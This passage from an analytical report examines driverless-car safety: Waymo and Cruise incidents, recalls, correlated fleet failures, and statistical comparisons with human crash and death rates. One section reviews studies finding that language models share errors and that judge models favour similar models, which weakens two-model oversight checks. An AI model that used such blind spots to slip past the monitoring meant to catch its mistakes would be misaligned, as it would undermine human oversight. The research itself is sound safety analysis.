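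| Term | Cars | Ships |
|---|---|---|
| R, harm that the machine prevents | 33 to about 72 of every 100 crashes, depending on how the cars drive | 47 of 100 accidents less likely, and no crew on board to be hurt |
| L, harm that people used to prevent | Not estimated | 16 of 100 accidents more likely, and fires often worse; averted accidents not counted |
| N, harm from new failures | Not estimated | Not estimated |

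Suppose, for simplicity, that every crash does the same harm, and start with 100 crashes. With the estimate by Mueller and colleagues, the equation becomes:

crashes after = 100 − 33 + L + N = 67 + L + N

With PAVE's estimate it becomes 28 + L + N. Driverless cars would therefore reduce crashes if lost recoveries and new failures added fewer than 33 crashes in the first case, or fewer than 72 in the second. These margins are large, but a machine only slightly worse than drivers at averting crashes could eliminate them. If drivers avert 100 potential crashes for every one that happens, they avert 10,000 for every 100 crashes. Failing to avert about one in 300 of these would cancel the whole gain in the first case, and failing to avert about one in 140 would cancel it in the second. The true ratio of averted crashes to actual ones could be much lower or higher.

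For ships, the equation does not give even a rough total, because Wróbel and colleagues estimated the direction of each change but not its size. A few disastrous fires could outweigh many prevented groundings, or the reverse. They also left out piracy, terrorism and other deliberate attacks, including the hijacking of an unmanned ship through its computers, which would be a new kind of failure.

Researchers could estimate L better by recording near misses. An NHTSA study finished in 2006 used instruments in 100 cars to record near-crashes as well as crashes. To estimate L from such recordings, researchers would have to test how an automated car handles the same situations, including those in which the human driver slowed down early enough to avoid even a near-crash. They can't estimate N from recordings of human drivers, but the crash records of driverless cars that already carry passengers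 include all three terms.

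## How error is distributed in autonomous systems

When a driverless car misjudges a gap in traffic, the error may have begun years earlier, with a choice about the car's goals or with missing training data, whereas a human driver makes the error and finds out within seconds. Every car with the same software may also repeat it. Crash records include the results of errors in automated systems but don't show where they arose.

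### One decision at a stopped school bus

When a driverless car approaches a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, the car should stop and wait until the arm folds back. Whether it does depends on ten stages.

| Stage | Who or what acts | Possible error | How long it can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of goals | Managers and engineers | They give too much weight to keeping out of other vehicles' way | Years, until two goals conflict |
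| Training data | Data teams | They include too few buses with the arm out | Until a car meets an unusual bus |
| Maps | Mapping staff | They mark the road layout wrongly | Until a car uses that road |
| Perception | Software | It misses the lights in low sun | Seconds |
| Prediction | Software | It predicts that the bus is about to leave | Seconds |
| Planning | Software | It sends the car past too early | Seconds |
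| Software updates | Engineers and testers | They improve one part and upset another | Days to months |
| Remote assistance | An assistant | The assistant gives the car a wrong answer | Seconds |
| Maintenance | Technicians | They leave a camera dirty or out of line | Until the next inspection |
| Where to operate | Managers and officials | They allow cars near schools at pick-up time | Until incidents form a pattern |

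A software flaw in an autonomous system can last for years, even if each error it causes lasts only seconds. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going. The error was in the planned response, not in perception. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the affected systems dated back to March 2022, so the flaw may have existed for four years. On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive while its engineers worked on a permanent remedy.

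Errors at different stages can also combine. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* describes how a car could hit a pole in its path if the map lacked a hard road edge in front of the pole and the perception software gave the pole a low damage score. Either a correct map or a correct score would have prevented the collision.

Engineers can badly underestimate how often components fail together. Kroll and colleagues criticise multiplying the failure probabilities of individual components and then ignoring the tiny result. Suppose the map is wrong for one pole in 1,000 and the damage score is wrong for one in 1,000. Multiplying gives a one-in-a-million chance that both are wrong for the same pole. But poles in odd places may be hard for both the mapping staff and the software. If half the wrongly mapped poles also get a wrongly low score, the true figure is one in 2,000, or 500 times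 higher. Kroll and colleagues add that such estimates tend to assume proper maintenance, which organisations undervalue.

### An update that sent cars past school buses

Waymo had already programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles when a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led the software to calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way. The car then drove past the bus to stop obstructing it. The feature for keeping clear of buses had not caused this behaviour before the update. Someone who tested the new predictions in isolation could have found them better than the old ones.

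Waymo's software release reached most of its fleet in mid-September, and the first known case of a car illegally passing a school bus followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company corrected all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. By then it had received 12 citations linked to the flaw, though no car had hit anyone. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. However, Austin's school district counted five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software.

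The district also wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils travelled to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka asked the company whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The Waymo that passed a bus in Austin on 12 January did so at 7:55 a.m., so the company was still operating at pick-up time. The NTSB found that the car had stopped before any other vehicle did. It set off again after the remote assistant's wrong answer. Correcting the software's predictions could not prevent a violation that came from remote assistance.

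Reviewers may miss such problems because they don't fully understand what they are approving. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) warns that AI tools can produce safety documents that look coherent to people who would struggle to explain the system. Bloomfield proposes that everyone involved in such a decision state what they understand, so that others can challenge it.

### The Cruise crash, second by second

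The crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 began with human errors. A woman crossed against the signal and stopped in the road because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The driver of a Nissan hit her without braking first, then fled. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed what the Cruise car did from two reports Cruise had commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

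| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened | Where the error arose |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 to 5.3 before | She crosses the Cruise car's lane while it speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because the software predicts that she will be clear in time | Prediction, planning |
| 4.8 before | Her predicted path and the Nissan's could meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them | Prediction |
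| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Human driver |
| 0.78 before | She enters the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet ahead, and braking at once would avoid her | Perception |
| 0.25 before | The software orders the car to brake and steer | Perception |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact | Perception |
| 1.78 after | The car stops on top of her | |
| 1.83 after | The car moves off towards the kerb and drags her | Planning, location |
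| Within 5 after | Remote staff connect and find the car already pulling over | Remote assistance |
| 8.8 after | The car comes to its final stop | |

The car pulled over because Cruise had designed it to clear the traffic lane after a minor collision. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, but a location error kept the software from detecting this. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify a person, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car stopped after about 20 feet because a wheel was slipping; otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

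Exponent found no hardware or software failures and no maintenance problems. It conceded that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the remote staff, and suspects that public complaints about stalled robotaxis had pushed the designers towards moving it quickly. A bystander called the emergency services, and neither Cruise nor its contractors appear to have done so.

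Cruise then made it harder for others to find these errors. More than 100 people at the company, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time it briefed regulators and the press. A paralegal wrote the one-day report to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging, and Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director approved a draft account that left it out. The ten-day report left it out too. Cruise also kept its fleet on the road, reasoning that the event was extremely rare. For three weeks, people in San Francisco shared the streets with cars that could have done the same thing again, until California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one reason the department gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise told NHTSA about the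 dragging on 2 November and recalled 950 cars.

### Cars that waited for an answer

During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, many Waymos asked for confirmation and waited for help when they should have moved, the opposite of the Cruise car's error. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these requests as a precaution during early deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of junctions and other cars had to swerve around them.

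Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had little trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. their requests for help began to far exceed the usual number, and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The total includes some ordinary waits in traffic. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. It also reported that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

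A small rise in requests can cause long waits. Suppose 70 assistants each need a minute to answer a car's request. They can keep up with 65 requests a minute. If requests rise by less than a quarter, to 80 a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait more than four minutes.

The city's transport agency found 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters had to move another on their way to the burning substation that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The surge had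 overwhelmed both the staff who helped the cars and the staff who were supposed to help the city deal with them, but none of these problems would appear in crash statistics.

Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. That should prevent a similar queue, but people will also catch fewer of the software's mistakes at dark junctions.

### Ten faults a day, or ten thousand at once

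The Waymos stalled together because they followed the same rule and depended on the same staff. An average can hide correlated errors like these.

In a fleet of 10,000 cars, each car might have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault each day. Alternatively, all the cars might share a flaw that a particular event triggers on 1 day in 1,000.

| | Unrelated faults | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average faults per day | 10 | 10 |
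| Most days | 4 to 17 | 0 |
| Worst day in about 1,000 | 21 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a whole year without a fault | Practically none | 69% |

A company with enough staff to retrieve 30 cars a day could easily handle the unrelated faults. On the one day with the shared flaw, it would be unable to retrieve 9,970 cars.

The general formula for how much the daily number varies is:

standard deviation = √(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

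Suppose a fleet has 10,000 cars, each with a 0.1% chance of a fault on any given day. The standard deviation of the daily number of faulty cars is about 3 if faults are uncorrelated and 316 if they are perfectly correlated. A correlation of only 0.01 between any two cars, which would be hard to notice by comparing two cars, raises it from 3 to 32.

Correlation between faults also makes a good safety record less informative. Ten thousand cars that run for a year without a fault complete 3.65 million car-days. If faults are unrelated, the upper limit on the risk, at 95 percent confidence, is about 1 in 1.2 million per car per day. But if a fault would strike every car on the same day, the year provides only 365 independent tests, and the limit is about 1 in 120 per day, no matter how many cars are running.

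Real flaws have fallen between these extremes, because a shared flaw affects only the cars that meet its trigger. In December 2023, two Waymos hit the same towed truck within minutes of each other after their software wrongly predicted how it would move (Waymo, 2024). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covered 444 cars, any of which might have made the same mistake behind that truck. The errors in highway construction zones that led to Waymo's 2026 recall also clustered in a way that unrelated faults rarely would. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car entered a closed zone on 11 April, five did on 19 April and seven on 18 May.

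A fault can affect many more cars when it occurs in something they all depend on. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, which made the cars stop where they were, and mentions several rear-end collisions. If that is right, stopping was meant to make a single car safe but created a hazard when at least 100 cars did it together. The article adds that a draft national standard would require cars to cope on their own when communications or remote assistance fail.

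### Staged updates and varied designs

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few cars first. Suppose it tries an update on 100 of its 10,000 cars. If each car has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance per day of meeting the situation that reveals a flaw, a week's trial has about a 50 percent chance of finding it, and a 30-day trial about 95 percent. If the trigger is a citywide event that happens on 1 day in 1,000, the 30-day trial has only a 3 percent chance of including it. The trial still helps if the event happens during it, because the flaw affects 100 cars instead of 10,000.

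The school-bus flaw reached wide use even though several weeks passed between the release and its wide use. Releasing updates in stages also slows repairs. Waymo took 12 days to install the correction across its fleet, and the last citation it linked to the flaw came during that period, on 14 November. A company can reduce the risk during such a delay by restricting where its cars drive until they all have the repair, as Waymo did with flooded roads.

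Using more than one design makes it less likely that a whole fleet will fail at once. If half of a 10,000-car fleet runs on one system and half on another, and each system has its own flaw that is triggered on 1 day in 1,000, the average is still 10 faults a day. Failures happen on about twice as many days as with a single system, but each normally affects 5,000 cars instead of 10,000. If the triggers are unrelated, the whole fleet fails together on only one day in a million. However, the company has to maintain two systems, and it gains little if both use the same faulty map or depend on the same remote staff.

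### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Two systems may also fail together because they learned from similar data, even if different companies built them. The best evidence comes from language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public sets of test results and a task screening job applicants. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options in a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

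Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even across companies and architectures. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved, and that models acting as judges favoured others similar to themselves.

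Running two models and calling a person when they disagree is a common safeguard, but it is less effective when the models make the same mistakes. If they give the same answer in 60 percent of the cases where both are wrong, comparing them catches only the other 40 percent. It would catch 67 percent if they chose wrong answers at random. These figures come from written tests of models older than those of late 2026, so they don't measure how often two driving systems would miss the same pedestrian. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that a second company's model fails independently.

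### Human errors cluster too

Drivers' mistakes aren't independent either. Drunk driving is concentrated at night and at weekends, ice makes many drivers skid on the same morning, and people who had similar driving lessons may share bad habits. Drivers also copy each other. In Austin, after the Waymo halted for the stopped school bus, four other cars passed the bus, and a fifth followed the Waymo past it.

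Clusters of human error are usually much smaller, relative to the number of drivers, than clusters of error in automated vehicles. Suppose 10,000 drivers together make an average of 6 serious mistakes a day from Monday to Friday and 20 a day at weekends. The overall average is 10 a day, and a bad day has two or three times as many mistakes as a normal one. No single event makes all 10,000 drivers commit the same error at once, because they differ in skill, caution and sobriety. These differences also make some drivers far more dangerous than others.

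Weekend drinking is also predictable enough for police and hospitals to plan for it. Cities have less experience with a whole fleet stopping at once, although San Francisco had some warning. In June 2025, during an earlier emergency, its dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response, and the company acted only after the mayor sent a text message. The city has asked California's regulators to make driverless-car companies write emergency plans, test them with local agencies and expand them as their fleets grow.

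## Whether driverless cars have reduced total harm

Comparing the crash rate of driverless cars with that of people driving in the same places is the most direct test of whether the machines do less harm, because the crash rate already reflects all three terms of the harm equation. The IIHS published such a comparison in July 2026. Its researchers had estimated in 2020 that automation might prevent only a third of crashes.

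### How the IIHS compared cars with people

Crash records for automated vehicles and ordinary drivers aren't directly comparable. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report any physical contact involving an automated vehicle, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Ordinary drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police, including about a third of those that injure someone. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to make the two sets of records comparable.

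The researchers started with 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred while a person was driving, along with two that lacked a usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the event to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They always counted crashes that set off an airbag and usually excluded those in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases that remained in dispute.

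The researchers judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved cars from Waymo, 50 from Cruise, 10 from Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox and 10 from other companies. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so they could calculate a crash rate only for its cars, which were operating without a driver in 64 of the 89 crashes.

Excluding interstates and freeways, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, and people drove about 222 billion in the same urban areas. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be from 60 to 75 percent. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower (0.28 per million miles, compared with 1.49), though this figure is based on only 14 Waymo crashes.

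| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The IIHS press release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4 percent for Austin, a difference due only to rounding. Neither figure means much, because Waymo had two crashes in Austin, compared with the 1.9 expected at the human rate.

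Waymo did a larger share of its driving in San Francisco than people in the sample did, and human drivers there have a low crash rate. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the overall reduction from 68 percent to 67 percent, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result.

### How much depends on the researchers' judgement

Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes among the 736, and the result depends on how many of them count.

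| Crashes counted | Number | Rate per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Clearly or possibly reportable (the published result) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| The same, plus 16 percent of the rejected crashes | about 113 | 2.26 | 44% lower |
| All of them | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The bottom row is not a fair comparison, because it counts every Waymo crash, however minor, but only the human crashes that were reported to police. The row above it is a reasonable pessimistic case, because company reports mention police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes that the researchers rejected. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded, which seems unlikely. Their standard was also stricter on Waymo than on people, because real drivers report fewer crashes than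 a reasonable person would.

### Who hit whom

Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor in 23 of the 159 crashes, or 14 percent. Those crashes involved vehicles from all companies, including cars with a supervisor on board. For Waymo's driverless cars, the figure was 10 of 64.

The study gives no matching figure for human drivers, but a rough estimate is possible. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If one driver is the main contributor to each crash, human drivers in these cities are the main contributor about 2.3 times per million miles, compared with 0.2 times for Waymo. This comparison probably favors Waymo, because the researchers judged its part in each crash from descriptions the company wrote.

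Other people's accounts of Waymo's crashes can differ from the company's. When a line of cars ran into a stopped Waymo in Denver in August 2026, two drivers blamed the Waymo for stopping suddenly for no reason. Waymo said the car had stopped for a pedestrian. The police cited the driver who started the collision for following too closely, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026).

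In the IIHS data, other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40 percent less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars. With only 13 such crashes, that reduction could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the increase that frequent unexpected stops would cause. Waymos ran into the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

Most of the remaining crashes are rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hits the driverless car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that the Waymo had been struck from behind in 48 of them. Waymo's own mistakes came mostly from excessive caution. In October 2025, one of its cars drove onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane, where there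 was no shoulder. Four vehicles went around it safely, but a fifth swung out and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

### Waymo's own count

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over a much longer distance, 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

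| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

The 95 percent reduction means Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The larger mileage also settles some questions the IIHS study left open. In Austin, where Waymo has now driven 21 million miles, it reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In the IIHS data, its cars collided with cyclists slightly more often than human drivers did, but that finding rests on only three crashes.

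Waymo counts its own cars' crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the counties where it operates. It makes two adjustments that raise the human rate. It scales up the human number because drivers fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

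Both adjustments are defensible, but they change the result substantially. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Location has a larger effect. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 in the IIHS study, which also covered Oakland and other surrounding places. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of that gap. Using the IIHS's overall human rate instead of Waymo's lowers the reduction to about 55 percent, which is still large. This comparison is also unfavorable to Waymo, because Waymo counts every alleged injury and the police do not.

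In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The number is an estimate of avoided crashes, and it counts people only by assuming that each crash would have hurt at least one person.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car. This matches police data, which don't list vehicles that nobody hit. But the pickup truck's fall near the Golden Gate Bridge would then not count against Waymo if neither vehicle touched its car. The omission favours driverless cars if they stop in dangerous places more often than human drivers do.

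### Empty cars, slow streets and drunk drivers

Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which makes the injury figures look better without affecting the overall crash rate. Among the empty cars, 19 percent of crashes involved an injury or had an unclear outcome in the records, compared with 45 percent among the occupied ones. If the empty cars had matched the occupied ones, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74 percent instead of 81. If every unclear outcome was also an injury, the reduction would have been about 61 percent. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injuries.

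Slower streets also make Waymo's injury record look better. Nearly half of its crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. About a fifth of the human crashes, but none of Waymo's, happened where the limit was above 45 mph. Since slow impacts do less damage, some of the fall in injuries must come from the roads rather than the driving. The effect on the number of crashes is less clear, because slow city streets have more junctions, pedestrians and parked cars per mile. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit for both groups, so researchers can't correct for this.

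Night driving probably makes Waymo's crash record look worse in comparisons with human drivers. About 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo does more of its driving at night, when people crash more often.

The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so it is an easier standard to beat than a careful driver's record. If incapacitated drivers account for about 10 percent of crashes, as in the 2005 to 2007 survey, a rough correction would lower Waymo's advantage from 68 to 65 percent. The effect on deaths would be greater, since drunk driving is involved in close to a third of them. The correction makes sense for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver, but not for a city that wants to know what happens when robotaxis replace its present drivers,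 since some of those drivers are drunk.

Waymo's cars are newer than most, but that seems to explain little of their lower rate of injury claims. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which covered 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, the rate was 92 percent lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90 percent lower than for recent human-driven models.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said in January 2026 that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of autonomous vehicle safety. The IIHS study partly addresses that complaint, because its researchers do not work for Waymo and chose their own method, but they still relied on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions. A company that left out crashes or overstated its mileage would look safer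 than it was, and Cruise did omit the dragging of a pedestrian from its report.

### Companies that don't publish their mileage

The 68 percent figure applies only to Waymo. A company with a good record has more reason to publish its mileage than one with a bad record, so treating Waymo as typical would probably make driverless cars in general look safer than they are.

Cruise had 41 crashes in driverless operation that met the IIHS standard, 38 of them in 2023. Its cars were, or may have been, the main contributor in 22 percent of these crashes, compared with 16 percent for Waymo. Cruise's crash rate per mile is unknown.

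William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best driverless systems crash less often than people but that nobody can say this of the whole industry (*L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, 2026). Among the newer services, Zoox won federal approval in 2026 to charge for rides in its purpose-built vehicles, and the newspaper reported that it had 18 crashes in California in about the first nine months of that year. Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin in September, and federal regulators began to investigate whether the company had certified it properly. Tesla's robotaxis there stopped running at 11 p.m., so even if the company published its mileage, comparing them with people who drive at all hours would favor them.

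Crash counts alone can mislead in either direction. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, mainly because it had many more cars there. The newspaper also reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, but NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report the most trivial incidents during that period, which accounts for an unknown part of the fall. In the IIHS study, which applied one standard throughout, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, a change small enough to be due to chance.

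### Deaths

By the end of August 2026, three people had died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. All three Waymos were empty, and none appeared to be at fault.

- In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of cars at a traffic light, including a Waymo. A passenger in another car and a dog died. Shaban reported that this was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.
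- On 14 September 2025, an 18-year-old motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, collided with a Waymo that was turning. Seconds later another car hit him and drove off, according to Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025).
- On 7 August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a man who had walked into the road and knocked him into the opposite lane. The police said that a Waymo then hit him, whereas Waymo said that he struck the rear of its car, which had slowed to about 5 mph. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* gives both accounts.

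To judge whether this is a good record, we need to know how many fatal crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. This counts everyone whose vehicle was in the crash, whoever was to blame, so a fair comparison has to include Waymo's blameless crashes too. If fatal crashes happen independently, the chance of seeing none is:

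P(no fatal crash) = e^(−expected number)

At the human rate, about 1.1 deaths would be expected over the 50 million miles Waymo drove up to the end of 2024. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would therefore have about a 33 percent chance of causing no deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths in the IIHS study is very weak evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly.

| Waymo's driverless miles | Expected fatal crashes at the human rate | Actual | Chance of so few at the human rate |
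|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million (to December 2024) | 1.1 | 0 | 33% |
| 127 million (the total cited in January 2026) | 2.8 | 2 | 47% |
| 271 million (to June 2026) | 6.0 | 2 | 6% |

The last row leaves out the death in Dallas, which happened after June and outside the five cities where Waymo counts its miles. Two fatal crashes instead of six is a reduction of two thirds, but with numbers this small the true effect could be anything from a 96 percent reduction to a 21 percent increase.

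The 6 percent also depends on applying a human death rate from four cities up to 2024 to later driving in five cities. If the human death rate on the slower streets Waymo uses were half as high, the expected number of deaths would be three, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be 43 percent. If the human rate left out a third of deaths to allow for drunk drivers, the chance would be 24 percent. One more Waymo death would also raise the 6 percent. On 16 November 2026, a crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

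Comparing Waymo's fatal crashes per mile with the national death rate mixes two measures, and it once made Waymo look worse than the average American driver. When Waymo had driven 127 million miles, Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided them by its two fatal crashes. He got one every 64 million miles, compared with one death every 80 million miles nationally. The national figure divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle on the road, so a two-car crash that kills one person counts once. Under the measure used for Waymo, the same crash would count once for each driver. Human drivers in the IIHS cities did worse than Waymo by that measure, with one fatal crash every 45 million miles. By June 2026, Raifman's method would have given Waymo one every 136 million miles.

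Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. It also cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This suggests the cars could prevent many deaths, but Waymo ran the simulation itself and included only crashes that people had failed to avoid.

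### How many miles would be enough

RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, set out the difficulty before any driverless taxi was in service. They concluded that autonomous vehicles would need "hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions" to demonstrate their safety. The simplest case is a fleet that never has a fatal crash. The rule that limited the risk after 500 safe treatments in Tyler also gives the distance needed for 95 percent confidence that such a fleet is at least as safe as people:

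miles needed = 3.0 ÷ human rate

RAND used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. At that rate, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

To show that its fatal crash rate is lower than the IIHS's figure of one every 45 million miles, a fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive about 136 million miles. Waymo has had two, which raises the requirement to about 286 million miles, slightly more than it had driven by June. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it must have passed that total soon afterwards. But a third fatal crash in the same cities would raise the requirement to about 350 million.

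Passing this test would show only that Waymo's cars were no deadlier than human drivers. Measuring how much safer they are would take far more driving. To estimate a death rate to within 20 percent, researchers need about 96 fatal crashes, which would take about 4.4 billion miles at the human rate. A safer fleet would have to drive even farther to have that many.

Koopman suggests that about 2 billion miles would allow a clear comparison. Human drivers in the IIHS cities would have about 44 fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet twice as safe would have about 22, a difference too large to be due to chance. A fleet 20 percent safer would have about 35, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

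### When the software changes

All these calculations treat Waymo's miles as the record of a single driver. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applies his warning about new releases to every software update and every change in the places and conditions the cars drive in. He told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. The safe miles driven before the August 2025 release, for example, did not reveal the school-bus flaw.

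If Waymo followed this advice, it might never gather enough evidence about deaths. Its cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months that Understanding AI reviewed, or about 14 million a month. A version of the software that lasted one month and was only as safe as human drivers would have an average of 0.3 fatal crashes and a 73 percent chance of having none.

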